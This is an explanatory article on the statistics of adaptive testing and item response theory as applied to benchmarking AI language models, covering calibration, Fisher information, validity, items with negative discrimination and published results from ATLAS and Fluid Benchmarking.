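# Validity of scores from adaptively selected test items as measures of AI capability

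## Test items, ability and adaptive tests

In an adaptive test, software picks each question based on the test-taker's earlier answers. Right answers lead to harder questions and wrong answers to easier ones, and the result is an estimate of ability instead of a percentage correct. Examination boards have used such tests on people for decades. Since about 2016, researchers have applied the statistics behind them to AI systems, where much of the appeal is lower cost. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who argue for testing AI this way in *Position*, put the cost of running one language model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, at over 4,000 hours of GPU time, or $10,000 in API fees.

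AI systems that all answer the same questions can be ranked by percentage correct. An adaptive test gives different systems different questions, so their percentages aren't comparable: 80% on easy questions may reflect less ability than 50% on hard ones. Zhuang and colleagues imagine a medical AI that scores 20% on one benchmark and 99% on another, and ask which result to trust. Neither score means much until someone has measured how hard each set of questions is.

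### Items, ability and difficulty

An item is a single question or task, and an item bank is the set of items a test can draw from. The basic models treat every answer as right or wrong, but variants allow partial credit.

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give the probability of a right answer from two things: the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the item. Nobody observes ability directly. It is a quantity, written θ (theta), that testers infer from the answers and place on the same scale as the difficulty of the items. In the two-parameter model the probability is

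P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. When θ equals b, the probability is exactly one half, so b marks the point on the ability scale where test-takers go from usually failing the item to usually passing it. Discrimination sets how sharp that change is. With a = 1, a system one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a system one unit below it 27%. With a = 2 the figures are 88% and 12%. A negative a would mean that stronger systems fail the item more often than weaker ones, which is usually a sign that something is wrong with the item. Rodriguez and colleagues used this in 2021 to find annotation errors in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, as Zhuang and colleagues recount.

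If all items discriminate equally well, testers can set a to 1 for every item, and the formula reduces to the one-parameter or Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Its unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. A system one logit above an item's difficulty has odds of about 2.7 to 1 of getting it right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI, shows that if the model fits the data, the comparison between two systems comes out the same whichever item one uses, which makes the model attractive. The odds that system i gets an item right, divided by the odds that system k gets the same item right, equal exp(θᵢ − θₖ), which does not depend on the item's difficulty b.

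A system that answers a lower percentage of items correctly can still have a higher ability estimate if its items were harder. Suppose that system A gets 80% right on items that all have difficulty −1, while system B gets 50% right on items that all have difficulty +1. A's odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1, which puts its ability about 1.4 logits above the difficulty of its items, at θ ≈ 0.4. B's odds are even, so its ability equals the difficulty of its items, at θ = 1.

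Under the Rasch model, if all systems have answered the same items, the percentage correct contains all the information about ability in a system's answers, so it doesn't matter which items the system got right. Under the two-parameter model, the score has to give more weight to items that discriminate better.

Multiple-choice items need one more parameter, because a system that knows nothing will still get some of them right. The three-parameter model adds a floor c, the guessing parameter:

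P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four equally plausible options, c is about 0.25. This slightly changes the meaning of b, because a system whose ability equals the item's difficulty now succeeds 62.5% of the time.

All three models rest on two assumptions that AI systems can easily violate. The first is that all the items measure a single ability. If some systems are strong at mathematics and weak at coding, and others the reverse, no single θ can rank them on a bank that mixes the two. The second is local independence, which means that among systems of the same ability, getting one item right does not change the chance of getting another right. Items that share a reading passage or a prompt template can violate this assumption.

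### Calibration

These formulas require values of a and b for each item. Calibration is the estimation of these item parameters from the answers of earlier test-takers, here other AI models. Evaluators run a sample of models on the items and record the results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each item. They then look for the abilities and item parameters that make the observed answers most probable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning* describes this maximum likelihood approach alongside Bayesian alternatives. Evaluators then hold the item parameters fixed when they test new systems.

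A new benchmark therefore cannot start out adaptive, because testers must first run a pilot to calibrate its items. The resulting ability estimates also depend on who was in the pilot. Under one common convention, the average ability in the calibration sample is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so an estimate of 1.6 places a system 1.6 standard deviations above that group's average. Item difficulty also depends on the group. Zhuang and colleagues point out that tasks people find complex may be trivial for a language model, while the model can get a comparison of 9.12 with 9.9 wrong. An item bank calibrated on students therefore needs further work before testers can use it to measure AI systems.

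### How much an item reveals

An item that a system is almost certain to pass, or almost certain to fail, reveals very little about it. Fisher information makes this precise. It measures how much an item should sharpen the ability estimate at a given level of ability. For any right-or-wrong item it equals the squared slope of the probability curve divided by P(1 − P). In the two-parameter model the slope is aP(1 − P), so the information is

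I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) equals 1/4 − (P − 1/2)², which is largest when P is one half, and P is one half exactly when θ = b. The best item is thus the one whose difficulty matches the system's ability, and the most it can contribute is a²/4. (Where guessing is possible, the best item is slightly easier than that.)

Under local independence the information from separate items adds up. The standard error, which is the model's own statement of how far the estimate may be off by chance, is one over the square root of the total:

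SE = 1 / √(total information)

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency* gives 0.3 as an example of a target standard error, which requires a total information of about 11.1. The number of items needed depends heavily on how well they match the system, as the following arithmetic for items with a = 1 shows.

| Distance between ability and difficulty (logits) | Probability of the likelier outcome | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
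|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 45 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 57 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 106 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 246 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 630 |

Higher discrimination greatly reduces the number of items needed when their difficulty matches the system's ability. Twelve perfectly matched items with a = 2 give about the same precision as the 45 in the first row. But such items are useful over a narrower range. Two logits away from the system's ability, an item with a = 2 contributes 0.071 units of information, less than the 0.105 from an item with a = 1.

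### The adaptive loop

An adaptive test applies this arithmetic one item at a time. Nothing is known about the system at first, so the software assumes average ability and usually starts with an item of medium difficulty. The software marks each answer right or wrong, re-estimates θ from all the answers so far, and checks whether to stop. The estimate rises after a right answer and falls after a wrong one. If the test continues, the software computes the information of every unused item at the new estimate and picks the item with the most.

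The stopping rule may be a fixed number of items, say 50, or a target standard error, such as 0.3. A fixed length makes the cost predictable but gives less precise estimates for some systems than for others. A target standard error makes precision more even, but the test length varies, so evaluators often need to cap the number of items.

Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of ability until a system has got at least one item right and at least one wrong, so many tests begin with a Bayesian estimate, which combines the answers with a prior guess about ability. Early estimates are also poor, so an item chosen to suit the estimate may be a bad choice for the system's real ability. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy by Chang and Ying, who rate items over a range of abilities around the estimate and narrow the range as answers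 come in. With language models, one answer per item may not be enough, because the same model may pass an item once and fail it the next time unless evaluators switch off the randomness in its output.

If the item bank is well stocked at every difficulty level and the items discriminate about equally, adaptive selection leads every system to answer roughly half its items correctly. A weak system and a very strong one can both score 50%, differing only in the difficulty of the items they answered. Percentage correct is already unreliable for comparing systems that answered different questions, and under adaptive selection it becomes almost useless, so the comparison depends entirely on the item parameters.

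### From examinations to language models

Zhuang and colleagues trace adaptive testing to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905. The statistical version dates from the middle of the twentieth century. Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, helped to found item response theory in the 1950s and set out a theory of "tailored testing" in 1970. Allan Birnbaum supplied the Fisher information criterion for choosing items in 1968. Large adaptive examinations became practical only when computing became cheap. The GRE and the GMAT, which graduate and business schools use for admissions, became adaptive in the 1990s, and the SAT did so in 2023 and 2024. In 2016 Lalor and colleagues and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied item response theory to the results of AI systems, and later researchers used item parameters to shorten benchmarks. Rodriguez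 and colleagues, for instance, chose 50 items from a benchmark of nearly 1,000, and the resulting ranking of systems had a rank correlation of 0.9 with the ranking from the full set. Adaptive systems built specifically for AI models appeared later.

That is good evidence that a short test can replace a long one, but it doesn't help establish what the long test measured.

### Validity and precision

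The reference work on that second question is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education have published together since 1966. In the tradition of the Standards, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation of test scores for a stated use, so a test is never valid in itself. Each claim based on a score needs its own evidence, because the same ability estimate may be a sound basis for choosing between two versions of a model during development but a poor basis for certifying that a model cannot do something dangerous.

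Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* also gives a stricter definition from Denny Borsboom, under which a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Different causes can produce identical tables of answers, so scores alone can't establish validity. The chapter's example is a coding benchmark whose items came from a popular programming-tutorial site. Its rankings barely change when the test is repeated, but the top-scoring models are the ones with that site in their training data, so the rankings reflect memorized solutions rather than the ability to write code.

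Precision is narrower than validity because it concerns only chance error, which is all the standard error measures. If the item response model and item parameters are right, an adaptive test that stops at a standard error of 0.3 has estimated, to that precision, whatever made the system pass some items and fail others. The standard error will be just as small if the system passed some items by recalling memorized answers.

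Researchers disagree about how far adaptive scores can be trusted as measures of AI ability. Some hold that a lower estimate means lower ability, because calibration has already accounted for the difficulty of the items and made scores from different items comparable. Others argue that a system's answers also depend on what it met in training and how much effort it made during the test, so a fall in the estimate may come from ability, exposure or effort. Even Zhuang and colleagues, who favour adaptive testing, leave open whether the principles of human testing fully apply to AI or whether the field needs a "Machine Psychometrics" of its own.

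## Why a wrong answer lowers the estimate

If the chance of answering an item correctly rises with ability, a weaker system is always more likely than a stronger one to get it wrong. A wrong answer is therefore evidence that the system is weaker, which supports reading a lower estimate as a sign of lower ability.

### One wrong answer

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what testers believe about θ before they see the answer. The software multiplies the prior at each value of θ by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answer for a system of that ability. After rescaling, the product is the posterior, or updated belief. Take any two abilities, one high and one low. A wrong answer multiplies the odds of the high one against the low one by

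(1 − P(θ_high)) / (1 − P(θ_low))

and this ratio is below one whenever P rises with θ. The odds move the same way for every such pair, so the whole distribution shifts down, and its mean and median fall with it. The peak of the distribution cannot rise either, because every ability above the old peak was no more probable to begin with and has now lost more ground. The only prior that doesn't move is one that puts all its weight on a single value of θ.

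The proof doesn't require a logistic curve or a known item difficulty. It also holds at any point in a test, because the posterior after each answer serves as the prior for the next.

The size of the fall does depend on the item. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the item has a = 1, and the system gets it wrong. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is −θ²/2 + log(1 − P(θ)). The first term has slope −θ and the second has slope −P(θ), so the peak lies where the two slopes sum to zero:

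θ = −P(θ)

For an item of medium difficulty, b = 0, the solution is about −0.40, since a system at −0.40 has a 40% chance of passing such an item. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) also use the peak of the posterior to score language models. The table gives the peak for three items after a wrong answer and after a right answer, for which the equation becomes θ = 1 − P(θ).

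| Item | Estimate before | After a wrong answer | After a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −2) | 0 | −0.77 | +0.11 |
| Medium (b = 0) | 0 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| Hard (b = 2) | 0 | −0.11 | +0.77 |

A wrong answer lowers the estimate by the probability that a system at the new estimate would have passed the item. The drop is therefore large when the system fails an easy item, which is surprising, and small when it fails a hard one. With this prior and a = 1, no single wrong answer can lower the estimate by more than one unit.

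Guessing changes the right-hand column but not the column for wrong answers. In the three-parameter model, the chance of a wrong answer is (1 − c) times what it would be without guessing, and this constant factor does not move the peak. But the chance of a right answer changes shape. If c = 0.25, a right answer on the hard item raises the estimate only to 0.26, because it could plausibly be a lucky guess. The model has no similar parameter for accidental wrong answers.

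### A falling percentage and a falling estimate

A system with ability θ = 1 answers 73% of items correctly at difficulty b = 0, 50% at b = 1 and 27% at b = 2, though its ability is the same throughout. If an adaptive test starts it on medium items and moves to harder ones, its percentage correct falls from 73% towards 50% while its ability estimate rises from 0 towards 1. A system with θ = −1 answers 27% of the first items correctly and closer to half of the later, easier ones, so its percentage rises while its estimate falls. Both percentages approach 50%, as they do in any well-matched adaptive test.

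Even if every system fails half its items, the estimates don't all sink, because right answers raise them again. With a = 1, a right answer raises the estimate in proportion to 1 − P, and a wrong answer lowers it in proportion to P. When the system with θ = 1 takes items with b = 2, it answers correctly 27% of the time, with an upward effect of 0.73, and incorrectly 73% of the time, with a downward effect of 0.27, so the effects cancel on average.

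Over a run of items, the estimate keeps falling only if the system fails more often than the item parameters predict for a system at that estimate. The inference from a whole test is therefore weaker than the inference from one answer, because the net direction of many steps depends on the predicted success rates, and so on the values of a and b, while the direction of a single step requires only that P rises with θ. Once the item parameters are fixed, the software can adjust only θ, so it also records excess failures as low ability when the cause is low effort.

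The statistical model treats ability as constant during the test, so a wrong answer lowers only the testers' estimate of it. The likelihood of a set of answers is the product of one factor per item, so the order of the answers does not affect the final estimate. A system that passes its first 20 items and fails the next 20 ends with the same estimate as one that gives the same answers to the same items in a mixed order. Each answer changes the estimate less as evidence accumulates. The first wrong answer on a matched item lowers the estimate by 0.40, but after 39 matched items, a wrong answer on the next one lowers it by less than 0.05.

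### What counts on a fixed set of items

When all systems answer the same items, the formulas have a consequence that is easy to get wrong. Write u = 1 for a right answer and u = 0 for a wrong one. In the two-parameter model, the likelihood of a system's answers is then proportional to

exp(θ × Σ a·u) / Π (1 + exp(a(θ − b)))

where the sum and the product run over all the items. The denominator is the same for every system, because it depends on the items and not on the answers. The answers affect the estimate only through Σ a·u, the number right with each item weighted by its discrimination. Statisticians call such a quantity a sufficient statistic. In the Rasch model, where a = 1 throughout, it is simply the number right.

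The sum does not include the difficulty of the items a system passed, even though passing a hard item looks more impressive than passing an easy one. If two systems get the same number right on a fixed set, and one passes a hard item that the other fails, it must have failed an easier item that the other passed, and that surprising failure offsets the surprising success.

A system that passes only an easy item can get a much higher estimate than one that passes only a hard item. In a two-item example, item 1 is hard and discriminates weakly (b = 2, a = 0.5), while item 2 is easy and discriminates sharply (b = −2, a = 2). With a standard normal prior, a system that passes only item 1 gets an estimate of −1.23, and one that passes only item 2 gets −0.09. Difficulty does affect the comparison when systems answer different items, as in an adaptive test, because the denominators of their likelihoods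 differ.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, describe two language models that look like a counterexample. Their adaptive test, ATLAS, uses the three-parameter model, with item parameters estimated from thousands of language models. Both models score 0.833 on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, but the ability estimate is 1.2 for model A and 0.6 for model B. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to model A's success on harder items, which raw accuracy doesn't reflect. Model A passes items with difficulty above 0.5 and discrimination above 1.5, while model B mainly passes items with difficulty below −0.5 and discrimination below 0.8.

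Li and colleagues kept only models that had answered every item, so A and B took the same test. Each failed about 175 of the 1,046 items, so they can differ on at most a third of the bank. The difficulty of the items on which they differ has no effect on A's lead in the two-parameter model and counts against A in the three-parameter model. In the three-parameter model, the weight of a right answer is a × L/P, where L is the probability of success without guessing and P is the overall probability of success. At θ = 1, with a = 1 and c = 0.25, a right answer has a weight of 0.99 on an item with b = −2 but only 0.60 on an item with b = 2, again because the system may have guessed.

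A's higher estimate must come from discrimination or from differences in the guessing parameters, which the paper doesn't give for this pair. Li and colleagues add that A's successes carry 2.3 times as much Fisher information as B's, but Fisher information concerns the precision of an estimate and can't explain why A's is higher.

An item gets a high discrimination value if the models that pass it also tend to do well on the rest of the bank. A's higher estimate therefore means the items it passed are better markers of whatever the bank as a whole measures. That's a good reason to rank A above B if the bank measures one ability, but if it measures several, B may be strong at something that few of the items test.

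On a full benchmark, ability estimates and accuracy usually agree closely. Li and colleagues report a correlation between them of 0.99 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and 0.96 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense completion. They stress that ranking by ability instead of accuracy moves 23% of models on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag by more than ten places, but by their count there are over 4,000 models, so ten places is a small change.

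### The assumptions behind the inference

The proof for one answer required assuming only that items are monotone, meaning that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. Estimating ability from a whole test also requires assuming that the items measure a single ability, that answers are locally independent, and that ability stays fixed during the test.

If a bank mixes mathematics and coding, a wrong answer on a coding item lowers an estimate that testers may also read as mathematical ability. Hofmann and colleagues avoided part of this problem by fitting a separate scale to each of six benchmarks. They also tried one scale for all six, and statistical models with several abilities, but both gave worse results. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, put 114 models on one scale across 32 sets of items and measured how far each model departed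 from its overall level on each set. The departures were modest but systematic. Reward models, which developers train to score the answers of other models, scored above their own average ability on items about preferred answers and below it on factual ones. A typical departure from that average was 0.2 to 0.5 units on a scale where the standard deviation among models is 1.

*Zipbench* (2026), a method for compressing benchmarks, reports more favourable evidence. It plots the success rates of 20 language models on four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, and finds that stronger models solve nearly everything weaker ones solve, and more. One dominant ability and monotone items would produce this pattern. But the plots show only the overall pattern, and individual items can depart from it without changing the plots much.

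When items are not locally independent, wrong answers still lower the estimate, but by the wrong amount. Two wrong answers on items of medium difficulty lower the estimate from 0 to −0.67. If both items depend on the same passage, and a system that misreads the passage is bound to fail both, the second wrong answer adds no information and the estimate should be −0.40. A later version of the ATLAS paper checks for this dependence with Yen's Q3, which measures how strongly two items' results remain correlated after the model accounts for ability. The average Q3 is close to zero on all five benchmarks, and only 0.2% to 2.1% of item pairs exceed 0.20. An adaptive test that drew several items from one cluster of dependent items would still report too small a standard error.

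The assumption that ability stays fixed during a test is easier to defend for AI systems than for people. Li and colleagues point out that a language model does not tire or improve with practice. This holds if testers present each item in a fresh context and the developer doesn't replace the model partway through. A system that keeps notes between items could learn during the test, and a single θ would then describe its average ability over the session.

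### Items that stronger systems fail more often

The direction of a single step depends on only one assumption, monotonicity. An item with negative discrimination violates it, so a wrong answer to that item is evidence of higher ability. With a = −1, b = 0 and the same standard normal prior as before, one wrong answer raises the estimate from 0 to 0.40. Software that mistakenly treats the item as a normal one with a = 1 lowers the estimate to −0.40.

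The first version of the ATLAS paper examined five common benchmarks: WinoGrande, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag, GSM8K and ARC. Its abstract says that 3–6% of items have negative discrimination, indicating annotation errors, and the body gives a narrower range of 3.2–5.7%. For example, 89% of the models pass WinoGrande item 247, although its discrimination is −0.43. Li and colleagues attribute this to linguistic quirks that models can exploit, which is a different fault from a wrong answer key.

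They also claim that item response theory deals with such items automatically, by cutting the weight of item 247 by 82%. That figure comes from squaring the item's discrimination, which is correct for calculating Fisher information and therefore how readily an adaptive test selects the item. But the figure is wrong for scoring, which uses the discrimination unsquared and with its sign. Because item 247 has a negative discrimination, passing it would lower a system's estimate.

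It is unclear whether any ATLAS score includes such an item. The paper reports the negative values for its "calibrated banks", but according to an appendix, calibration excluded items with negative discrimination. An earlier filter should also have removed nearly all of these items, because it dropped every item whose results correlated below 0.1 with total scores. The 3–6% is best read as a rough estimate of how common these items are in the raw benchmarks.

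Land and Bikel reached a similar overall figure by a different method. They fitted each item twice, once with a curve that rises to certain success as ability grows and once with a curve that falls to certain failure, and flagged the item if the falling curve made the observed answers more probable. This happened for 874 of 19,164 items, or 5%. The average conceals large differences:

- In multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH, under 1% of items were reversed.
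- In GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 4% (6 of 165 items).
- In the hardest chat items of RM-Bench, which tests how well AI models judge answers, it was 32%. Many RM-Bench items pair a forcibly brief answer, marked as the better one, with a detailed rival that contains an error.

Most of the flagged items look faulty. GPT-5.4, an AI model, reviewed the arguments for and against each item's answer key and judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. The items were flagged because strong models disagreed with the key, and Land and Bikel caution that GPT-5.4, also a strong model, may make the same mistakes as those models.

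A stricter test finds many more violations. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six language models from weakest to strongest on each benchmark and had every model answer every item 20 times. They flagged an item if the success rate dropped at any point in that ranking by more than chance would explain, even if it rose overall. They flagged between 3.79% and 57.59% of items, depending on the benchmark and the set of models.

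The low end of that range is no cause for concern, because this test, run at the 5% level, can flag up to 5% of sound items. The highest shares were on GPQA, at 48% or more with all three sets of models. On GSM8K the share depended on the models tested, rising from 3.79% with six Qwen2.5 models to 28.13% with models from several families. This suggests that many of the drops reflect differences in what the models are good at rather than faults in the items. Two models of nearly equal overall strength will each do better than the other on some questions, as would be expected if the questions drew on more than one ability. Hu and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to inspect an item, not as proof of a defect.

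Local drops in an item's curve do limited damage in an adaptive test. A wrong answer to such an item favors the higher ability over the lower one only when the two abilities lie on either side of the dip, and the other items can outweigh this effect. Items with strongly negative discrimination (a) are a greater risk. Fisher information depends on the square of a, so a rule that ranks items by information is as likely to select an item with a = −1.5 as one with a = 1.5.

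Testers can rule out negative discrimination values, as Hofmann and colleagues do by requiring a > 0. A reversed item then gets a discrimination near zero, so the test seldom selects it and a wrong answer on it barely moves the estimate. Testers can instead find and remove reversed items, but this can discard good questions. On the six GPQA Diamond items that Land and Bikel flagged, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong option. GPQA's wrong options are designed to attract non-experts, so these items may be working as intended. In a table of right and wrong answers, they look the same as items with a faulty answer key, so telling the two apart requires someone who knows the science.

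## The case that scores on different items are comparable

When Li and colleagues ran their adaptive test ATLAS on five benchmarks, pairs of language models shared an average of only 11% to 23% of their items, depending on the benchmark. Comparing two models' ability estimates is fair only if the choice of items doesn't bias the estimates. The choice could bias them because the software selects items based on the same answers it later scores.

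### Why the choice of items drops out

The probability of a complete test record covers both the items the software picked and the answers the system gave. It is a product with two factors per step:

s₁ × P(u₁ | θ) × s₂ × P(u₂ | θ) × s₃ × P(u₃ | θ) × …

P(u | θ) is the probability of the observed answer, right or wrong. The factor s is the probability that the software picks that item, given the items and answers so far. If the software always picks the most informative item, s = 1 for that item. ATLAS draws at random from the five most informative items, so s = 1/5 for each item it picks after the first.

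Each s may depend on earlier answers, but it can depend on θ only through them, because the software has no other access to θ. Given the recorded items and answers, the s factors therefore multiply the likelihood by the same amount at every value of θ. This changes neither where the likelihood peaks nor the posterior. The remaining factors give the likelihood of the same answers to the same items on a fixed test.

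A two-item adaptive test might start with an item at b = 0 and continue with one at b = 1 after a right answer or b = −1 after a wrong one. If a system fails the first item and passes the second, its estimate is −0.16, given a = 1 and a standard normal prior. A system that gave the same answers on a fixed test of those two items would get the same estimate. The stopping rule doesn't affect the estimate either if it depends only on the items given and the answers to them, so it makes no difference whether a test ended at item 30 by plan or because the standard error reached its target.

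Statisticians treat adaptive testing as a missing-data problem, in which the missing values are the system's answers to the items it was not given. Data are "missing at random" if the chance that an answer is missing depends only on answers that testers observed. Despite the name, the software may choose items by a fixed rule. In *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, Chang and Ying (2009) credit Mislevy and Wu (1996) and Mislevy and Chang (2000) with showing that adaptive tests meet this condition, so that most of standard maximum likelihood theory still applies.

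The title of the 2000 paper raises another worry: "Does adaptive testing violate local independence?" The likelihood requires only that the chance of passing a particular item, for a system of given ability, not depend on earlier answers. The two-item test above meets this requirement. A system with θ = 0 passes its second item 73% of the time if it failed the first and 27% of the time if it passed. The second answer therefore depends on the first, even among systems of equal ability, but only because the second item differs. On the item with b = −1, a system with θ = 0 has a 73% chance of success whatever it did before.

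The argument fails when an answer is missing for a reason that the observed answers don't capture. For example, if an evaluator discards items on which a system ran out of time instead of marking them wrong, and most of those answers would have been wrong, the estimate will be too high. Bias could also arise when an AI model does the marking. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, drop responses for which the automated judge returns no valid score. This biases the estimate if the judge fails more often on good responses than on bad ones, or vice versa, but not otherwise.

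### Whether the estimate reaches the true ability

The cancellation shows what a given record implies about θ, but not that a longer test will bring the estimate closer to the truth. An adaptive test chooses each item using an earlier estimate, so an unlucky start could in principle lead to a run of badly chosen items that never correct the error.

Chang and Ying prove that this doesn't happen under the Rasch model, assuming a bank with an item at every difficulty. The test moves steadily up or down in difficulty until the system has at least one right and one wrong answer, which makes a maximum likelihood estimate possible. After that, each new item has a difficulty equal to the latest estimate. As the number of items n grows, the estimate converges to the true ability θ with probability one (it is "consistent"), and its error, multiplied by √(n/4), approaches a standard normal distribution.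 The standard error is therefore about 2/√n, or 0.30 after 45 items. This is as precise as a test whose author knew θ in advance and matched every item to it. If the bank has gaps between difficulties, the estimate is still consistent and approximately normal for large n, but less precise.

Under the two-parameter model, an item whose difficulty matches the system's ability contributes a²/4 of information, where a is the item's discrimination. The usual rule of choosing the item with the most information would therefore favor an item with infinite discrimination. But such an item would contribute nothing if its difficulty differed at all from the system's ability. Chang and Ying still match difficulty to the latest ability estimate, but they require discrimination to stay between two fixed limits, both positive and finite. With that restriction, they again prove that the estimate is consistent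 and asymptotically normal.

Both limits on item discrimination are necessary. Without a lower limit, a test could use items with discriminations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Its total information would then never exceed 0.41, so its standard error would never fall below 1.56, however many items it used.

Chang and Ying use a counterexample to explain why discrimination needs an upper limit. In it, the k-th item has discrimination k³. The initial estimate is more than 2.64 units below the true ability, and it falls further when the system fails a long run of items by chance. The system then answers every item correctly. A correct answer on an item with very high discrimination is strong evidence that ability θ is above the item's difficulty b, but hardly any evidence of how far above, so each one raises the estimate only slightly past the difficulty of the last item. They show that these increases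 together can't bring the estimate more than 1.64 units above its initial value, so it stays at least one unit too low however many items follow.

The run of failures in this example is extremely improbable, because the items are far too easy for the system, but inconsistency only requires that the run's probability be above zero. The example is also unrealistic because, as one of the paper's reviewers observed, no real bank contains items of unlimited discrimination. A sharply discriminating item is informative only over a narrow range of ability, so it is of little use early in the test, when the estimate is still poor. Chang and Ying recommend starting with weakly discriminating items and saving the sharp ones for later, and in their simulations this order gave smaller errors than the reverse. ATLAS and the adaptive test of Hofmann and colleagues instead favour the most informative items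 from early in the test.

Because the three-parameter model, which ATLAS uses, allows for guessing, the equation that defines the maximum likelihood estimate may have several solutions. Chang and Ying replace it with an approximation that has only one, and recover the same guarantees. All their theorems assume an unlimited supply of items and describe what happens as test length approaches infinity, so they advise test designers to check real tests by simulation. The AI tests in this section often stop after 30 to 100 items, so experiments are needed to find out how well they work.

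### What scoring and selection each contribute

Hofmann and colleagues call their method Fluid Benchmarking. They calibrated it on 102 language models from a public leaderboard and tested it on six others, ranging from 2.8 to 65 billion parameters. To track progress during training, they evaluated 61 to 94 saved versions, or checkpoints, of each model. They used six benchmarks, which gave 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark.

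The study judged validity by how well a model's score on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that targets the same skill, such as WinoGrande for HellaSwag. It measured this as the average distance between the two ranks. For variance, it divided the sum of a training curve's ups and downs by the curve's net change, so a smoother curve gets a lower figure.

Comparing three methods separates the effect of scoring from the effect of item selection. The first selects items at random and reports the percentage correct. The second also selects items at random but reports an IRT ability estimate. The third, Fluid Benchmarking, also reports an IRT ability estimate but selects items adaptively.

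| Measure | Items | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, ability estimate | Adaptive items, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance | 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Rank distance | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank distance | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Variation | 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| Variation | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
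| Variation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that IRT scoring improves validity while adaptive selection reduces variance. Their results support this for tests of 50 or more items. At 100 items, rank distance falls by 8.2 places, 6.3 of them due to scoring, and variation falls by 13.7 points, 11.7 of them due to selection. The split is much less clear at ten items, where scoring alone removes more of the variation than selection does, and selection accounts for about 40% of the gain in validity.

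This helps explain why benchmarks shortened with item response theory (IRT) gave noisier results, which led Madaan and colleagues to write in 2024 of its "false promise". Hofmann and colleagues also found this noise. A fixed set of 100 items from tinyBenchmarks, a method that uses IRT to shorten benchmarks, had a variation of 30.5, compared with 19.8 for 100 random items. They attribute the difference to the set being fixed, because the same items cannot suit both an early checkpoint that does little better than chance and a finished model.

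Adaptive selection also avoids many bad items. In 100 items from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, random sampling included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while Fluid Benchmarking included only 0.01 because mislabelled questions tend to discriminate poorly.

The smooth curves of estimated ability are evidence that scores on different items are comparable. As OLMo1-7B improved during training, the HellaSwag items the software selected for it went from very easy to hard. If the estimated difficulties of the items had been erratic, the model's estimated ability would have jumped whenever the items changed. But a smooth curve can't rule out systematic errors in the difficulties. If calibration had placed all the hard items somewhat too high on the scale, the curve would stretch at the top but remain just as smooth.

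### Short tests against the whole bank

A more direct check is to give a system the whole item bank as well and see whether the short test leads to the same estimate. Agreement shows only that the short test can replace the whole bank.

Li and colleagues first split each benchmark randomly in half, ranked the models by ability on each half, and averaged the rank correlation between the halves over ten splits. The average was 0.981 on WinoGrande, compared with 0.943 for rankings by percentage correct. On HellaSwag both figures were above 0.99. Two sets of items that don't overlap can therefore give almost the same ranking. However, random halves are about equally hard, so this is an easier test than comparing systems that took easy items with systems that took hard ones, as adaptive testing requires.

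ATLAS provides the harder test. Li and colleagues used about 90% of over 3,000 models for calibration and the rest for evaluation. Each test ran until the standard error fell to 0.1, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. On HellaSwag, ATLAS used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items, and its estimates differed from the full-bank estimates by a mean of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. On TruthfulQA, the mean difference was 0.064 with 48 adaptive items and 0.103 with 100 random ones. On WinoGrande, accuracy was similar, with a mean difference of 0.155 for 70 adaptive items and 0.167 for 100 random ones.

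These errors are small, but on two of the three benchmarks they are larger than the test's standard error implies. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average size should be about 0.08. The average error on TruthfulQA is consistent with that, but on HellaSwag and WinoGrande it is about twice as large. Error in the full-bank estimates can explain little of the excess, because those estimates use many more items. Two systems whose error bars don't overlap could therefore be ranked in the wrong order more often than the standard errors imply.

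Inflated discriminations may be part of the reason. To reach a standard error of 0.1 with 41 items, each item must contribute about 2.4 units of information, which requires a discrimination above 3 even if every item's difficulty exactly matches the system's ability. Calibration estimates discrimination with error, so a rule that selects the items with the highest estimates will tend to pick ones whose discrimination was overestimated by chance.

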